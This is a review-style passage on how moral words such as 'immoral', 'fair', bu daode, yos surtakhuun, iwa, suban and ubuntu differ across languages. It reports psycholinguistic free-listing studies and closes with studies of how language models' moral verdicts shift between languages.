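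In *Moral sense*, Wierzbicka (2007) makes a similar case about the title phrase, which scientists often use for a supposedly universal human faculty. She finds no equivalent expression in Spanish, German or Chinese. English didn't have the phrase either until the philosophers Shaftesbury, Hutcheson and Hume introduced it, under the influence of John Locke's view that knowledge comes from the senses. Darwin and other British scientists adopted it from them. She argues that when modern writers such as Richard Dawkins describe the moral sense as a product of evolution, they are interpreting human nature through an English phrase.

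Wierzbicka's history is a good reason to be suspicious of the phrase "moral sense", but it gives little support to Machery's second premise, because a language can lack the phrase and still have a word for the moral domain. German has no expression like "moral sense" but has the adjective *moralisch*, and Spanish has *moral*. The history also doesn't show whether the faculty exists, since people might have had a moral sense long before anyone named it.

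### What Mandarin speakers call immoral

The most detailed evidence about a translation of "immoral" concerns the Mandarin *bu daode* (不道德). *Bu* means "not", and *daode* combines old words for "way" and "virtue". Dictionaries and bilingual speakers agree that it is the right translation. Buchtel and colleagues asked 16 bilingual students in Hong Kong to translate "immoral", and 15 wrote *bu daode* and the other wrote a variant of it. When another 31 students were given a choice between *bu daode* and a word that means something like "evil", all of them chose *bu daode*.

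The researchers then asked 609 students in five cities to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…" in English or Chinese. In Vancouver, stealing made up 18% of the examples and killing 8%. In Shanghai, the most common examples were littering (8%) and spitting in the street (7%), and Chinese students almost never mentioned killing.

People may omit killing from such a list only because it doesn't come to mind, so in a second study all 480 participants, again students, judged the same 26 acts. For each act, they chose one of three descriptions: "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". The table shows how many chose "immoral" or *bu daode*. The Western group combines Canadians and Australians.

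| Act | Western | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitting in the street | 11% | 42% | 70% |
| Swearing loudly in public | 16% | 35% | 75% |
| Being disrespectful to one's parents | 30% | 59% | 74% |
| Killing a person | 81% | 75% | 42% |
| Stealing | 83% | 72% | 56% |
| Intentionally hurting someone | 76% | 65% | 55% |
| Cheating on one's spouse | 83% | 92% | 79% |

The contrast between spitting and killing is an extreme case. Over half of the Beijing students applied *bu daode* to stealing and to hurting someone, and they differed little from Westerners on adultery. *Bu daode* overlaps with "immoral", but it extends further into everyday behaviour and fits the gravest harm less well. The middle option was slightly broader in Chinese ("wrong/not good"), which may have drawn some answers away from *bu daode*. This can't explain why Beijing students used the term so much more often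 for spitting.

Students in Hong Kong read the same Chinese word as those in Beijing but applied it differently. In the sentence-completion study, the frequencies of their examples correlated at 0.58 with Melbourne's and only 0.15 with Shanghai's. Buchtel and colleagues attribute this to Hong Kong's mixed Chinese and Western heritage, especially in moral education. Communities that write a moral word with the same characters can apply it to different things, so finding the correct translation isn't enough to know how people use it.

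A third study tested what the acts that people call immoral have in common. It recruited 128 Americans online and 315 people in mainland China, partly online and partly at a Beijing university, and asked them to rate how harmful and how uncivilised each of the 26 acts was. The researchers correlated these ratings with the share of each group that called the act immoral:

| Correlation with the share calling an act immoral | United States | Mainland China |
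|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Incivility | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The two groups agreed closely about which acts were harmful (correlation 0.80), so the difference can't come mainly from Chinese participants seeing more harm in spitting or less in killing. They seem to apply *bu daode* mostly to uncivilised acts. Buchtel and colleagues link this to Confucian ethics, which treats courteous behaviour as a way to develop good character. Chinese education policy also links courtesy with morality. Under a 2006 regulation, schools should produce citizens with "public morality and civilized behavior and customs".

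### Free-listing "immoral" and "uncultured"

If Mandarin speakers don't separate morality from civility as sharply as English speakers do, their examples of the two should overlap more. *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming* (Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius, 2018) tested this by free-listing, in which people list every example of a category that comes to mind. Anthropologists use this method to learn what a word means to its speakers without imposing their own definition. Each of the 349 participants, from the United States, mainland China and Lithuania, listed at least five actions that were either "immoral" or "uncultured". The Mandarin word for "uncultured" was *bu wenming*, which also means "uncivilised".

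| Language | Shared items in the two top tens | Shared items in the two top twenties |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 7 | 12 |
| Lithuanian | 3 | 5 |
| English | 1 | 2 |

Being loud in public, littering and spitting were the top three acts on both Mandarin lists. The American lists had little in common. Killing came first among immoral acts, with 82% of participants naming it, while swearing and farting tied for first among uncultured ones. Only one Chinese participant listed killing as *bu daode*. Lithuanian was much closer to English than to Mandarin, so English isn't alone in separating the two ideas, and the pattern could be broadly Western.

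The size of the difference depends partly on the English word. "Uncultured" suggests poor manners or poor taste, which helps explain why nobody gave murder as their first example. Buchtel and colleagues used "uncivilized", and Americans rated killing as very uncivilised, at 5.0 on a six-point scale. A free-listing study with that word might have found more overlap in English.

Dranseika and colleagues also ran a statistical test that probably exaggerates the contrast. They pooled the ten most common items from each of the six lists, giving 39 different items, and measured how much each item's frequency differed between the two lists in each language. The median difference was 1.8 points in Mandarin, 6.7 in English and 8.9 in Lithuanian. But about two-thirds of the items came only from the American and Lithuanian lists, and an act that Chinese participants rarely mentioned in either list counts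 as a difference near zero. The simple overlap counts avoid this problem and show the same pattern.

The researchers tried two more Chinese words that might match "immoral" better. *Bu lunli*, which is close to "unethical", brought to mind insulting people, fighting, adultery and failing one's parents. Only two of its ten most common examples were also in the American top ten for "immoral". None of the three Chinese words covers the same acts as "immoral". The closest was *bu hefa*, "illegal", which shared four items with the American list: killing, stealing, cheating and rape.

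### Why a low figure for killing isn't approval

For killing, 42% of the Beijing students chose "immoral", the other 58% chose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", and none chose "not wrong at all". They all considered killing wrong and disagreed only about which word of blame fits. Similarly, English speakers who wouldn't say that "rude" is the best word for murder still disapprove of it.

The harm ratings support this reading. Mainland Chinese participants rated the harmfulness of killing 5.86 out of 6 on average, and Americans rated it 5.97. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that some Chinese speakers see killing as a matter for the law because it is "too extreme" for *daode*. Chinese tradition has long treated criminal law as a tool for people whom moral education can't reach, while ordinary people show their virtue in small daily acts. In the free-listing task, a third of participants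 named killing as an example of *bu hefa*. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the law forbids the gravest acts in every country.

A later experiment avoided the word altogether. Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019), in *Beyond the Moral Domain*, gave 566 participants at a university in Shenyang, in north-east China, short scenarios and asked whether each act was wrong. They also asked whether it would still be wrong if society and respected people accepted it, and if everyone in another country did. Someone who answered yes to all three questions showed what the researchers call a strong normative conviction. These are some of the results:

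| Scenario | Strong conviction that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Laughing at a disabled person | 95% |
| Killing a squirrel | 91% |
| Spitting | 87% |
| Cheating in an exam | 72% |
| Not visiting one's parents | 68% |
| Being loud on a bus | 48% |
| Wearing revealing clothes | 5% |

None of the scenarios involved killing a person, but the results show that Chinese participants firmly condemn cruelty even though harmful acts are not the first examples of *bu daode* they think of. A questionnaire with only "immoral" and "not immoral" as answers would have hidden this, and a language model test limited to whether an act is *bu daode* would hide it too.

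### A Mongolian word from the Soviet era

Mongolian had no word for morality until the beginning of the Soviet period, when translators coined *yos surtakhuun* for a European idea that had arrived through Russian. *Yos* is an old word for custom, rule or the proper way of doing things, and it covers how to treat a guest, where to sit in a yurt and how to behave towards the natural world. *Surtakhuun* means roughly "things that have been taught". The full term is now in everyday use, in newspapers and children's books as well as academic writing.

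To find out what *yos surtakhuun* now means, Berniūnas asked 95 people, mostly students in their early twenties, to list actions that fit either the term or its opposite, *yos surtakhuungui*. Respect was the most common example of *yos surtakhuun* (41%). Disrespect was the most common example of *yos surtakhuungui* (33%), followed by lying and being a burden to others (16% each). Only two people mentioned killing.

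Berniūnas compared these lists with the American and Chinese ones using Smith's salience index, which takes account of how early people mention an item as well as how many mention it. If *N* people write lists, *L<sub>i</sub>* is the length of person *i*'s list and *R<sub>i</sub>* is the item's position in it, then

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{L_i - R_i + 1}{L_i}$$

where anyone who leaves the item out adds nothing to the sum. An item that everyone puts first scores 1, and one that half of them put second in a list of three scores 0.33. Disrespect scored 0.25 in Mongolian, compared with 0.66 for killing in English and 0.34 for spitting in Mandarin. So respect is the leading idea in Mongolian, but it doesn't dominate the category in the way that killing dominates "immoral" for Americans.

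The Mongolian lists averaged only three items, perhaps because they came at the end of a roughly 15-minute questionnaire. Short lists leave out less obvious examples, so they are weak evidence of everything the word covers. But the length of the lists probably doesn't explain why killing is missing. Americans who listed killing put it second on average, so it would usually have appeared even in a list of three.

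Berniūnas concludes that Mongolians don't typically associate their term for "moral" with harm or fairness. This is somewhat too strong, since stealing (12%), violence (8%), cheating (6%) and lying were all among the 17 most common answers. Berniūnas suggests that lying may belong under disrespect, but the suggestion is explicitly tentative and based on a remark by a Mongolian friend. The sample also included few older people, and herders may use the word differently. The study does show fairly clearly that coining a translation for a word doesn't carry over its original meaning. Mongolian speakers seem to use the new term largely for the older ideas behind *yos*.

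### Distinctions without words

The free-listing studies can't show whether people draw a distinction their vocabulary doesn't mark. A different study in Mongolia is more useful here because, like the Shenyang study, it never asked about the word. In *Are there different moral domains?*, Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa (2016) gave 266 students scenarios about harm, fairness, authority, group loyalty and purity, as well as breaches of convention. The first five categories come from a theory by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that most cultures moralise all of them while educated Westerners focus on harm and fairness. The researchers counted an act as moralised if people thought it was wrong and would still be wrong if a trusted authority or a whole country accepted it.

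| Scenario | Judged wrong | Moralised, of those who judged it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Punching a stranger for fun | 41 of 43 | 83% |
| Never repaying a friend's loan | 51 of 51 | 78% |
| Eating one's dog after a car killed it | 37 of 47 | 68% |
| Eating noodles with one's hands | 27 of 41 | 67% |
| Addressing a professor with the informal "you" | 35 of 41 | 66% |

The researchers report that participants moralised all five of Haidt's domains, while the two conventional scenarios fell just short of statistical significance. Eating the dog counts as moralised (p = 0.033) and eating with one's hands doesn't (p = 0.083), although the percentages are nearly identical. The p-values differ because more people judged eating the dog wrong, which made that sample larger. The tests also used a baseline of 50%, but someone answering two yes-or-no questions at random would produce the moral pattern only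 25% of the time. Both conventional scenarios would easily reach significance against a 25% baseline.

In direct comparisons, which are more informative, participants moralised harm and unfairness significantly more than breaches of convention, but the differences for authority, loyalty and purity could easily be due to chance. Mongolians therefore seem to distinguish harming people from bad manners, even though the closest Mongolian term to "moral" doesn't express that distinction. This counts against Machery's first premise. But the distinction is one of degree, and most people who objected to the bad manners thought them wrong whatever anyone else said, contrary to what Turiel's theory predicts.

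The Chinese results are even harder to fit into Turiel's scheme. Participants in Shenyang were about as convinced that spitting is wrong as that killing a squirrel is, and less convinced that cheating in an exam is. The best predictor of their strong convictions was whether they considered an act uncivilised, followed by whether they considered it harmful. Dranseika and colleagues also mention a comparative study, *Moralization East and West*, in which Chinese participants moralised typically conventional offences more often than Americans did.

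These experiments weaken Machery's argument but give some support to its conclusion. People can hold a norm to be binding everywhere without having a word like "moral" for it, so the lack of a word is poor evidence that they lack the attitude. But the norms they treat this way differ between countries and don't match the boundary that English speakers draw around "moral". Machery and his colleagues have tried to find such boundaries directly, with a questionnaire that asks people whether each of 20 judgements is a moral one. Early results suggested that Americans separate moral from non-moral norms sharply and that Indians don't. The questionnaire relies on the word "moral", though, so in a language without a close equivalent, the answers will depend on the translator's choice of word.

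### A defence of the distinction

A 2024 philosophical defence of the distinction between morality and convention accepts much of this evidence. It characterises basic moral norms by seven features: they guide action, no institution enacts them, they are important and hard to change, they are meant to apply to everyone, they bind people regardless of their desires, they outweigh other considerations, and they concern harm and fairness. Norms about purity or respect for elders may share some of these features, but the defence treats them as secondary additions that each culture makes to a common core.

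The best evidence for a common core comes from young children. Infants under a year old prefer a puppet that helps another to one that hinders it, and toddlers expect people to share things equally. Researchers have also found that young children in Korea, Hong Kong, the Virgin Islands and Amish communities distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. The Hong Kong result is relevant here, though Hong Kong adults use *bu daode* ("immoral") in a more Western way than Beijing students do.

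The defence can also account for the evidence that people treat some harmful acts as less wrong in other times and places. In one study, 89% of participants thought slavery was wrong in ancient Greece and Rome, only 4 percentage points fewer than for the American South. Adults who think slavery was always wrong may still blame ancient slave owners less, because it was harder for those owners to see that it was wrong.

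However, a universal concern with harm and fairness doesn't imply a universal category of the moral. People everywhere could condemn cruelty and cheating without grouping them together and setting them apart from spitting or disrespect. The defence is also explicitly about how people should best understand morality, with the caveat that some ordinary usage won't fit. It gives talking loudly on a phone in a train as an example of something that isn't morally wrong, but being loud in public was the most common example of *bu daode* behaviour in the Mandarin lists. Even if a philosopher can reasonably call that a secondary norm, a translator who renders *bu daode* as "immoral" has to know that Mandarin speakers will apply the term to someone talking loudly on a train.

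## Virtues and duties that English cannot name in one word

Words for particular virtues and duties can be as hard to translate as "moral". Yoruba, Akan and Zulu have everyday moral terms that no single English word matches, and some English words, including "fair", have no one-word match in some other languages. People often call these terms untranslatable. That can mean three different things, and the evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

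### Three meanings of "untranslatable"

A word may have no single-word equivalent in another language. Even a long explanation in that language may leave out part of the word's meaning, or the speakers may not have the concept at all.

A language can lack a word for a concept that its speakers know and can describe. English has no native word for the German *Schadenfreude*, but English speakers are familiar with the concept, and "pleasure at someone else's misfortune" explains it well. Language Log's *No word for fair?* (2009) quotes the journalist James Surowiecki, who points out that nobody takes the missing word to mean that Americans don't enjoy other people's failures.

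Claims that a concept is missing are the hardest to test. Wierzbicka (2006), in *On Folk Conceptions of Mind, Agency and Morality*, argues that nobody can disprove the existence of a concept that has no outward sign. She therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that people have a concept without a word for it. This rule is reasonable, but how people judge cases is also an outward sign of a concept, as with the Mongolian students in the previous section.

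### Explaining words with 65 simple meanings

Wierzbicka and her fellow linguist Cliff Goddard think any language can explain any word of another if the explanation uses only very simple words. Their system, the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, consists of 65 semantic primes, such as SOMEONE, PEOPLE, DO, KNOW, THINK, WANT, GOOD, BAD and BECAUSE, and the ways of combining them that all languages supposedly share. The philosopher Leibniz had a similar idea three centuries ago, which he called "the alphabet of human thoughts".

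A prime must be impossible to define in simpler terms, and every language must be able to express it with a word, part of a word or a fixed phrase. Wierzbicka recounts in *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later* (2021) how the list grew from 14 primes in 1972 to 65 in 2014, as linguists tested it on more languages. Eleven of the original 14 are still on the list, which she now considers complete.

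To explain a word, a linguist collects examples of its use, works out what they have in common, and writes this down in short clauses made of primes. The clauses sometimes include a few slightly more complex words, such as "child" or "water", that linguists have already explained. An explanation of "fair" can't mention rules or equality, because those words would need explaining too. The finished paraphrase should fit the cases where speakers use the word and no others, and it should translate into any other language without changing meaning.

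If this works for every word, then every word can be adequately paraphrased in any language. It would also explain how people can acquire a concept that their language lacks. Wierzbicka says German speakers could borrow "fair", and the new concept that came with it, because they already had the simpler concepts it is made of. They couldn't have borrowed a prime this way, because a prime isn't made of simpler concepts.

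Wierzbicka also wants people to be able to discuss global ethics without relying on English concepts. One principle she proposes is "It is bad if people want to do bad things to other people." This is probably easy to translate and hard to disagree with, but it doesn't settle which things are bad. Two communities could accept it and still disagree about whether a parent may smack a child.

### "Fair" as an English word

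English speakers often assume that every language has a word for "fair". Wierzbicka argues that none does, except where it has borrowed the English one. Her paraphrase of "That's not fair", said about something that a person X did, has roughly these steps:

| Wording | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "X did something bad" | The speaker condemns the act |
| "if other people know about it they will say the same" | The speaker expects others to agree |
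| "when people want to do some things with some other people" | The people involved are taking part in something together, such as a game, a class or a sale |
| "they know that they can do some kinds of things" | They are free to pursue their own aims |
| "they can't do some other kinds of things" | This freedom has limits |
| "it will be bad for these other people" | The limits protect the others taking part |
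| "people can think that no one will do things like this" | Everyone relies on the others to respect the limits |
| "X did something like this" | X went beyond the limits |
| "other people can say to X: 'you can't do things like this'" | The others have a right to protest |

Wierzbicka leaves equality out of the paraphrase because an only child can call a father "strict but fair", although there are no siblings to treat equally. If the father forbids television before homework, he also has to allow it afterwards, so the rule limits him too. The step about taking part in something together helps separate "fair" from "just". English speakers might call a king just and a teacher fair, because a teacher and pupils work together in a way that a king and his subjects don't.

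The French word *juste* covers more than "fair" does. When the psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children for examples of things that were *pas juste*, they mentioned lying, stealing and breaking things, as well as cheating at games and sharing a cake unequally. His English translator wrote "not fair", though few English speakers would call breaking a plate unfair. Someone who read only the translation would think Piaget had asked about fairness.

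Wierzbicka also uses a story from Australia. Ann, an Aboriginal woman whose daughter had been ill, asked her friend Janet, the storekeeper's wife, to open the shop on a Saturday afternoon, when it was closed. Janet refused because other people would then expect the same, but gave Ann some of her own bread. Ann regarded Janet as a sister and thought she wasn't behaving like one. Wierzbicka concludes that Ann's culture has no concept of fairness. The story doesn't establish this, because Ann may have understood fairness and still thought that a sister should come first.

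The claim that no other language has an equivalent of "fair" is probably too strong. A Slovene reader told Language Log that *pošten* matches it almost exactly. Swedish readers disagreed about *rättvis*. One said that it means exactly "fair", while another said that its noun means "justice", which makes the philosopher John Rawls's phrase "justice as fairness" very hard to translate. The Swedish edition of his book uses a phrase meaning "justice as reasonableness", and the German version keeps the English word "Fairness". A more defensible claim is that some languages don't separate "fair" from "just" as English does.

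Wierzbicka traces the modern concept to seventeenth- and eighteenth-century British political thought, especially John Locke's. Mark Liberman, the linguist who wrote the Language Log article, found "fair play" in the work of Robert Henryson and John Skelton, two poets born in the fifteenth century, in passages that weren't literally about games. Wierzbicka thinks the opposite of "fair play" was originally "foul play", so "fair" didn't yet imply rules by itself. Liberman thinks the concept was already there, whichever word expressed it.

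There is also little evidence that having the word changes how people behave. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. According to the economist Bart Wilson, average offers range from 26% to 48% across cultures. But changing the set-up can move them between 28% and 44% within the United States, so differences between cultures needn't come from language. Liberman had seen no convincing evidence that language affects the offers.

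"Fair" isn't the only English word of this kind. In *Współczesne dylematy moralne przez pryzmat dwóch języków*, a comparison of moral debate in English and Polish, Wierzbicka (2006) also finds no adequate Polish equivalents for "privacy", "entitled", "committed" and "evidence".

### Yoruba: character and the duty to say how you know

The main Yoruba word for moral evaluation is *iwa*. It means both "character" and "morality", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *African Ethics*, and can also mean "being" or "nature". The usual translation is "character", but this doesn't convey how closely Yoruba speakers connect a person's character with how carefully they speak.

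The best-known study of this connection is by the philosophers Barry Hallen and J. Olubi Sodipo. Kalumba, a critic of the work, says it began in 1970, took nine years and analysed the meanings of key Yoruba terms. Hallen reports that people judge someone's *iwa* from their *isesi*, or behaviour, which includes speech as well as actions. He lists four valued kinds of behaviour: being scrupulous about the basis for a claim, listening well, speaking thoughtfully and being patient.

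Being scrupulous matters so much because Yoruba speakers distinguish *imo* from *igbagbo*. Translators usually render these as "knowledge" and "belief", but Hallen argues that *imo* covers only what a person has witnessed and understood, while *igbagbo* covers everything they have accepted from someone else, including most of what people learn from school and books. An English speaker can say "I know that Napoleon lost at Waterloo", but by this standard the statement is *igbagbo*, which a careful person accepts only as possibly true.

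Suppose two people disagree about what car a friend drives. If one has seen the car, that person has *imo*. If neither has seen it and they phone the friend to ask, both still have only *igbagbo*, though of a very reliable kind. To turn it into *imo*, they would have to look at the car. If they can't, they can question witnesses and discuss the matter until, in the Yoruba phrase, the words have come together.

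This creates a duty to make clear how you know what you are saying. English has no single word for this duty. "Honesty" comes close, but English speakers would usually describe someone who sincerely repeated a false rumour as honest. By the standard Hallen describes, presenting the rumour as known would count against the speaker's *iwa*. Translating *imo* as "know" therefore makes a serious fault look like a harmless way of speaking.

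It is uncertain how many Yoruba speakers follow such a strict standard. The study relied heavily on conversations with *onisegun*, traditional healers, who may use these words more carefully than other people. Fayemi and Azeez, in *Epistemic Unfairness in Barry Hallen's Account of Agency in Yoruba Moral Epistemology*, object that the account treats some people unfairly as sources of knowledge. Even so, Hallen's work is good evidence against one kind of untranslatability, because he explains *imo* in a few paragraphs of English even though it has no one-word English equivalent.

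### Akan: having no character and not being a person

To say that someone is immoral, Akan speakers in Ghana usually say *onni suban*, "he has no character". In *African Ethics*, the philosopher Kwame Gyekye, a native Akan speaker, reports similar expressions in Ewe, Igbo, Shona and Sotho. The English word "ethics" also comes from a Greek word for character, and the Arabic term for ethics, *akhlaq*, also means "character".

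*Suban* covers honesty, generosity and compassion, but also the ability to act on what one knows to be right. Gyekye gives the example of someone who accepts that it is wrong to cheat the customs office and does it anyway. Akan speakers would say this person lacks good character. English speakers might call the person weak-willed, and reserve "he has no morals" for someone who doesn't care about right and wrong. The usual translation of *onni suban* as "he is immoral" doesn't convey this part of the meaning, or the idea that character comes from habit. In Akan thought, people are born neither good nor bad and become one or the other through repeated actions, so someone who says *onni suban* is criticising something that the person can still change.

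A stronger criticism is *onnye onipa*, literally "he is not a person". *Onipa* can mean "human being", as when a hunter says *oye onipa*, "he is a person", to stop a companion from shooting at what looks like an animal. But people also say *onnye onipa* of someone who is persistently cruel, selfish or ungenerous, and *oye onipa* of someone who is generous, peaceful, humble and respectful. Yoruba has a similar expression, *ki i se eniyan*.

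The literal English translation, "He is not a person", is misleading because it suggests that someone has no rights, and English speakers associate such language with propaganda against minorities. People use the original phrase to condemn someone's conduct. Gyekye says explicitly that someone described this way keeps all the rights of a human being and a citizen, and that the community should still care about him. A safety classifier trained on English could easily mistake the phrase for dehumanising speech.

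English has partial equivalents, such as "inhuman", but that word fits cruelty such as torture better than a mere lack of generosity. Akan personhood is also a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* describes an example from the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, in which Zambia's former president Kenneth Kaunda praised Margaret Thatcher as "truly a person". Kaunda meant that personhood is an achievement and that she had achieved a great deal of it, though the phrase would be strange praise in ordinary English.

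### Ubuntu and the danger of making one word mean too much

*Ubuntu*, a word in Zulu, Xhosa and related languages of southern Africa, also connects being good with being a person. It comes from the same root as *umuntu*, "person". Shona has a related word, *hunhu*, and speakers criticise someone's morals by saying *haana hunhu*, which Gyekye translates as "he has no character".

In *Ubuntu*, Murove (2024) translates the word as "humanness" and says that it implies compassion, kindness, courtesy and respect for others. English tends to separate courtesy from the other qualities. An English speaker might describe a doctor who is rude but devoted to her patients as a good person with bad manners, whereas her rudeness would presumably count against her *ubuntu*. "Humanity" is a natural one-word translation, but it suggests mercy more than politeness and also means the human species.

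Gade's *What is Ubuntu?* (2012) sorts explanations of *ubuntu* given by South Africans of African descent into two groups. In the first, *ubuntu* is a moral quality that a person has. In the second, it is a philosophy, ethic or worldview in which people are interconnected. A translator who always chose the second meaning would turn a neighbour's compliment about someone's character into a statement about a philosophy.

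This variety supports the objection that scholars treat *ubuntu* as more unified than it is. Some of its current meaning may also be a response to slavery and colonialism. Murove argues that people articulated the concept against the dehumanisation of Africans under both, and that it is now indispensable for rebuilding African societies. A writer who wants to help rebuild those societies has a reason to group many values under one name. Praeg's *A Report on Ubuntu* observes that most people think it is obvious what *ubuntu* is but struggle to explain it.

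A defender can reply that the different meanings are closely related. Gade finds that the concept of a person is central to both groups of answers. Having several meanings also doesn't make a word meaningless. "Fair" can also mean "moderate", as in "a fair amount", and this rarely confuses anyone. The reply works for everyday uses of *ubuntu*, where the context usually shows which meaning the speaker intends. It works less well for general claims about what *ubuntu* requires, because those requirements may depend on the definition.

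The same objection applies to "African ethics" as a category. Gyekye gives examples from six of the continent's roughly 2,000 languages. He acknowledges that Akan ethics isn't a miniature version of African ethics as a whole, but maintains that its values recur elsewhere with variations. His examples show that several languages express moral criticism through words for character, but not that these words cover the same acts. Free-listing studies like those in Mandarin and Mongolian would be a good way to find out whether they do.

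### Do all languages share the primes?

Wierzbicka's system requires every language to have a way to express each prime, and several specialists deny that every language does. The longest dispute concerns PART. Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia, and East Cree, in Canada, don't seem to have a general word for it. Wierzbicka replies that Warlpiri speakers can express the meaning with other words in the right context. For example, where St Paul writes that a body has many parts, the Warlpiri Bible says it has a head, arms, legs and many others, and "others" here can only mean parts.

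The linguist Ken Hale accepted that people share basic concepts but doubted that every language has words for them. In Miskitu, a language of Nicaragua, one could define the liver as "a thing of our body", but a similar phrase, "the thing of our stomach", can refer to an intestinal worm. Wierzbicka answers by adding context. If people's bodies in general have many "things" and the liver is one of them, "things" can't include worms.

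This defence makes the theory harder to test. If any phrase that conveys the meaning in a suitable context counts, then saying that every language has an expression for PART is close to saying that every language can express the idea somehow. Hale might well have accepted the second claim.

KNOW matters more for moral vocabulary because it appears repeatedly in the paraphrase of "not fair". The linguist Nicholas Evans reports that one verb in Dalabon, another Australian language, covers both "know" and "think". Wierzbicka and Goddard have published a detailed rebuttal. Hallen's account of Yoruba raises a similar problem, because a paraphrase that used *imo* for KNOW might imply that people had witnessed the rules for themselves. Wierzbicka could reply that the Yoruba verb has a broader meaning in some contexts, and that this broader meaning is the prime. Native speakers could check this fairly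 easily by judging a range of ordinary sentences. FEEL is also an open case in Igala, one of the Nigerian languages in which Faruna tested Gemini. Wierzbicka acknowledged in 2021 that a linguist's doubts about it had not yet been fully answered in print.

The method could still work if a few primes are not universal. Evans suggests that languages may share a core of simple meanings and differ in the rest. Paraphrases made only from the core would then work in every language, while others would be approximate in some.

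### Whether a paraphrase keeps the force of a word

Even an accurate paraphrase may not have the effect of the original word. People say "That's not fair" to protest, whereas Wierzbicka's paraphrase describes the conditions for a protest. It also describes pushing into a queue and rigging an election in the same terms, though rigging an election is far worse.

Supporters can answer that the primes include GOOD, BAD, VERY and FEEL, so a paraphrase can state how bad an act is and what people feel about it. Wierzbicka recounts in *Two levels of verbal communication, universal and culture-specific* that when Dirk Geeraerts and other linguists criticised the approach as "reductionist", Goddard replied that a paraphrase makes a word's complexity intelligible without removing it. This is a good answer to the charge of oversimplifying, but it is less convincing about a word's force, because a paraphrase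 can explain an insult without insulting anyone.

Wierzbicka moved from Poland to Australia, where her daughters grew up speaking Polish and English. When they thought she was treating them unfairly, they complained in Polish but borrowed the English word "fair" (*to nie fair*). This hurt her, and she told them she didn't think in such terms. Her paraphrase suggests that the complaint hurt because it treats a mother and her children as people who deal with each other under general rules. A Polish reader could understand the complaint from the paraphrase without feeling what the daughters or their mother felt.

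## How a model's moral judgements change with the language

A language model can give opposite moral verdicts on the same case when the user switches languages. Researchers have observed this repeatedly since 2024, but the cause is harder to establish. The model may understand one language less well, it may have learned real differences in values from the writing of different communities, or the translation may have changed the meaning of the question. Few experiments can separate these explanations, though some results fit one much better than the others.

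### Early tests with translated dilemmas

The Defining Issues Test is a psychological test that measures moral reasoning. The test-taker reads a dilemma, decides what the character should do, and ranks the four most important of 12 considerations. In a dilemma that researchers wrote in the same format, a software engineer has promised to officiate at his best friend's wedding, but only he can fix a bug that threatens customers' privacy. The considerations range from self-interest, such as whether he will lose his job, to abstract principles. The top four earn 40, 30, 20 and 10 points, and the main score counts only the points for considerations of principle. Someone who ranks such considerations first and third scores 60.

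Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues gave nine dilemmas of this kind to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat 70B (*Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, 2024). The models scored lower in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. ChatGPT scored 48 in English, 45 in Chinese, 42 in Russian and 26 in Hindi, which is no better than picking considerations at random. GPT-4's scores varied less and stayed above 40 in every language.

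A score no better than random choice suggests poor comprehension more than different values. But verdicts also varied between languages in which the models reasoned well. GPT-4's and Llama's verdicts in Russian differed most from those in English. Khandelwal and colleagues speculate that the models had learned local values, since Russia is far from English-speaking countries on a map of national values drawn from the World Values Survey. But the models' verdicts in Russian and Chinese also differed considerably, even though Russia and China are close together on that map. Nine dilemmas are too few to establish whether the models had learned local values.

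The same team tried a different approach in Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*. They told each model which value to put first in a dilemma, such as loyalty to a friend over professional impartiality, and checked whether its verdict followed. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

| Model | English | Spanish | Russian | Arabic | Swahili | Chinese | Hindi |
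|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.3 | 88.4 | 87.2 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 62.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.0 | 62.5 | 70.4 | 47.3 | 41.2 | 60.6 | 50.7 |
| ChatGPT | 58.8 | 49.8 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 49.8 | 53.3 | 51.8 |

Each instruction had an opposite, so a model that ignored the instructions and always gave the same verdict would score about 50%. ChatGPT did little better than that even in English, so its results are almost useless for comparing languages.

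GPT-4 only had to apply a ranking of values that someone else had chosen, which leaves little room for cultural differences. Its drop from 93% in English to 63% in Hindi therefore seems to come mostly from weak comprehension. But it also scored slightly lower in Chinese than in Swahili, which has far less text, so the amount of data can't fully explain the differences between languages.

Without instructions, GPT-4 often reversed its English verdict on whether a man may hide his meat-eating to rent a house in a vegetarian neighbourhood when asked in other languages. Some of these verdicts were unstable. In Swahili, GPT-4 gave its most common answer only 57% of the time when Agarwal and colleagues reordered the options and repeated the question. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether such differences reflect culture or poor performance.

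### Judgements from native speakers

Both of these studies used machine-translated dilemmas, so translation errors could explain some of the differences. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by adding UniMoral, a dataset whose scenarios and judgements they describe as collected separately in each language. In a version revised in 2026, they tested 13 open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated the other three datasets, two English (MoralExceptQA and ETHICS) and one Chinese (CMoralEval), into the remaining languages.

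The measure is weighted F1, which combines how many correct answers a model finds with how many of its answers are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect result. English scored highest on all the English-origin tests, as one would expect when people had judged the English versions. But English also led on UniMoral, where each language had its own human judgements:

| Language | Score on UniMoral |
|---|---|
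| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

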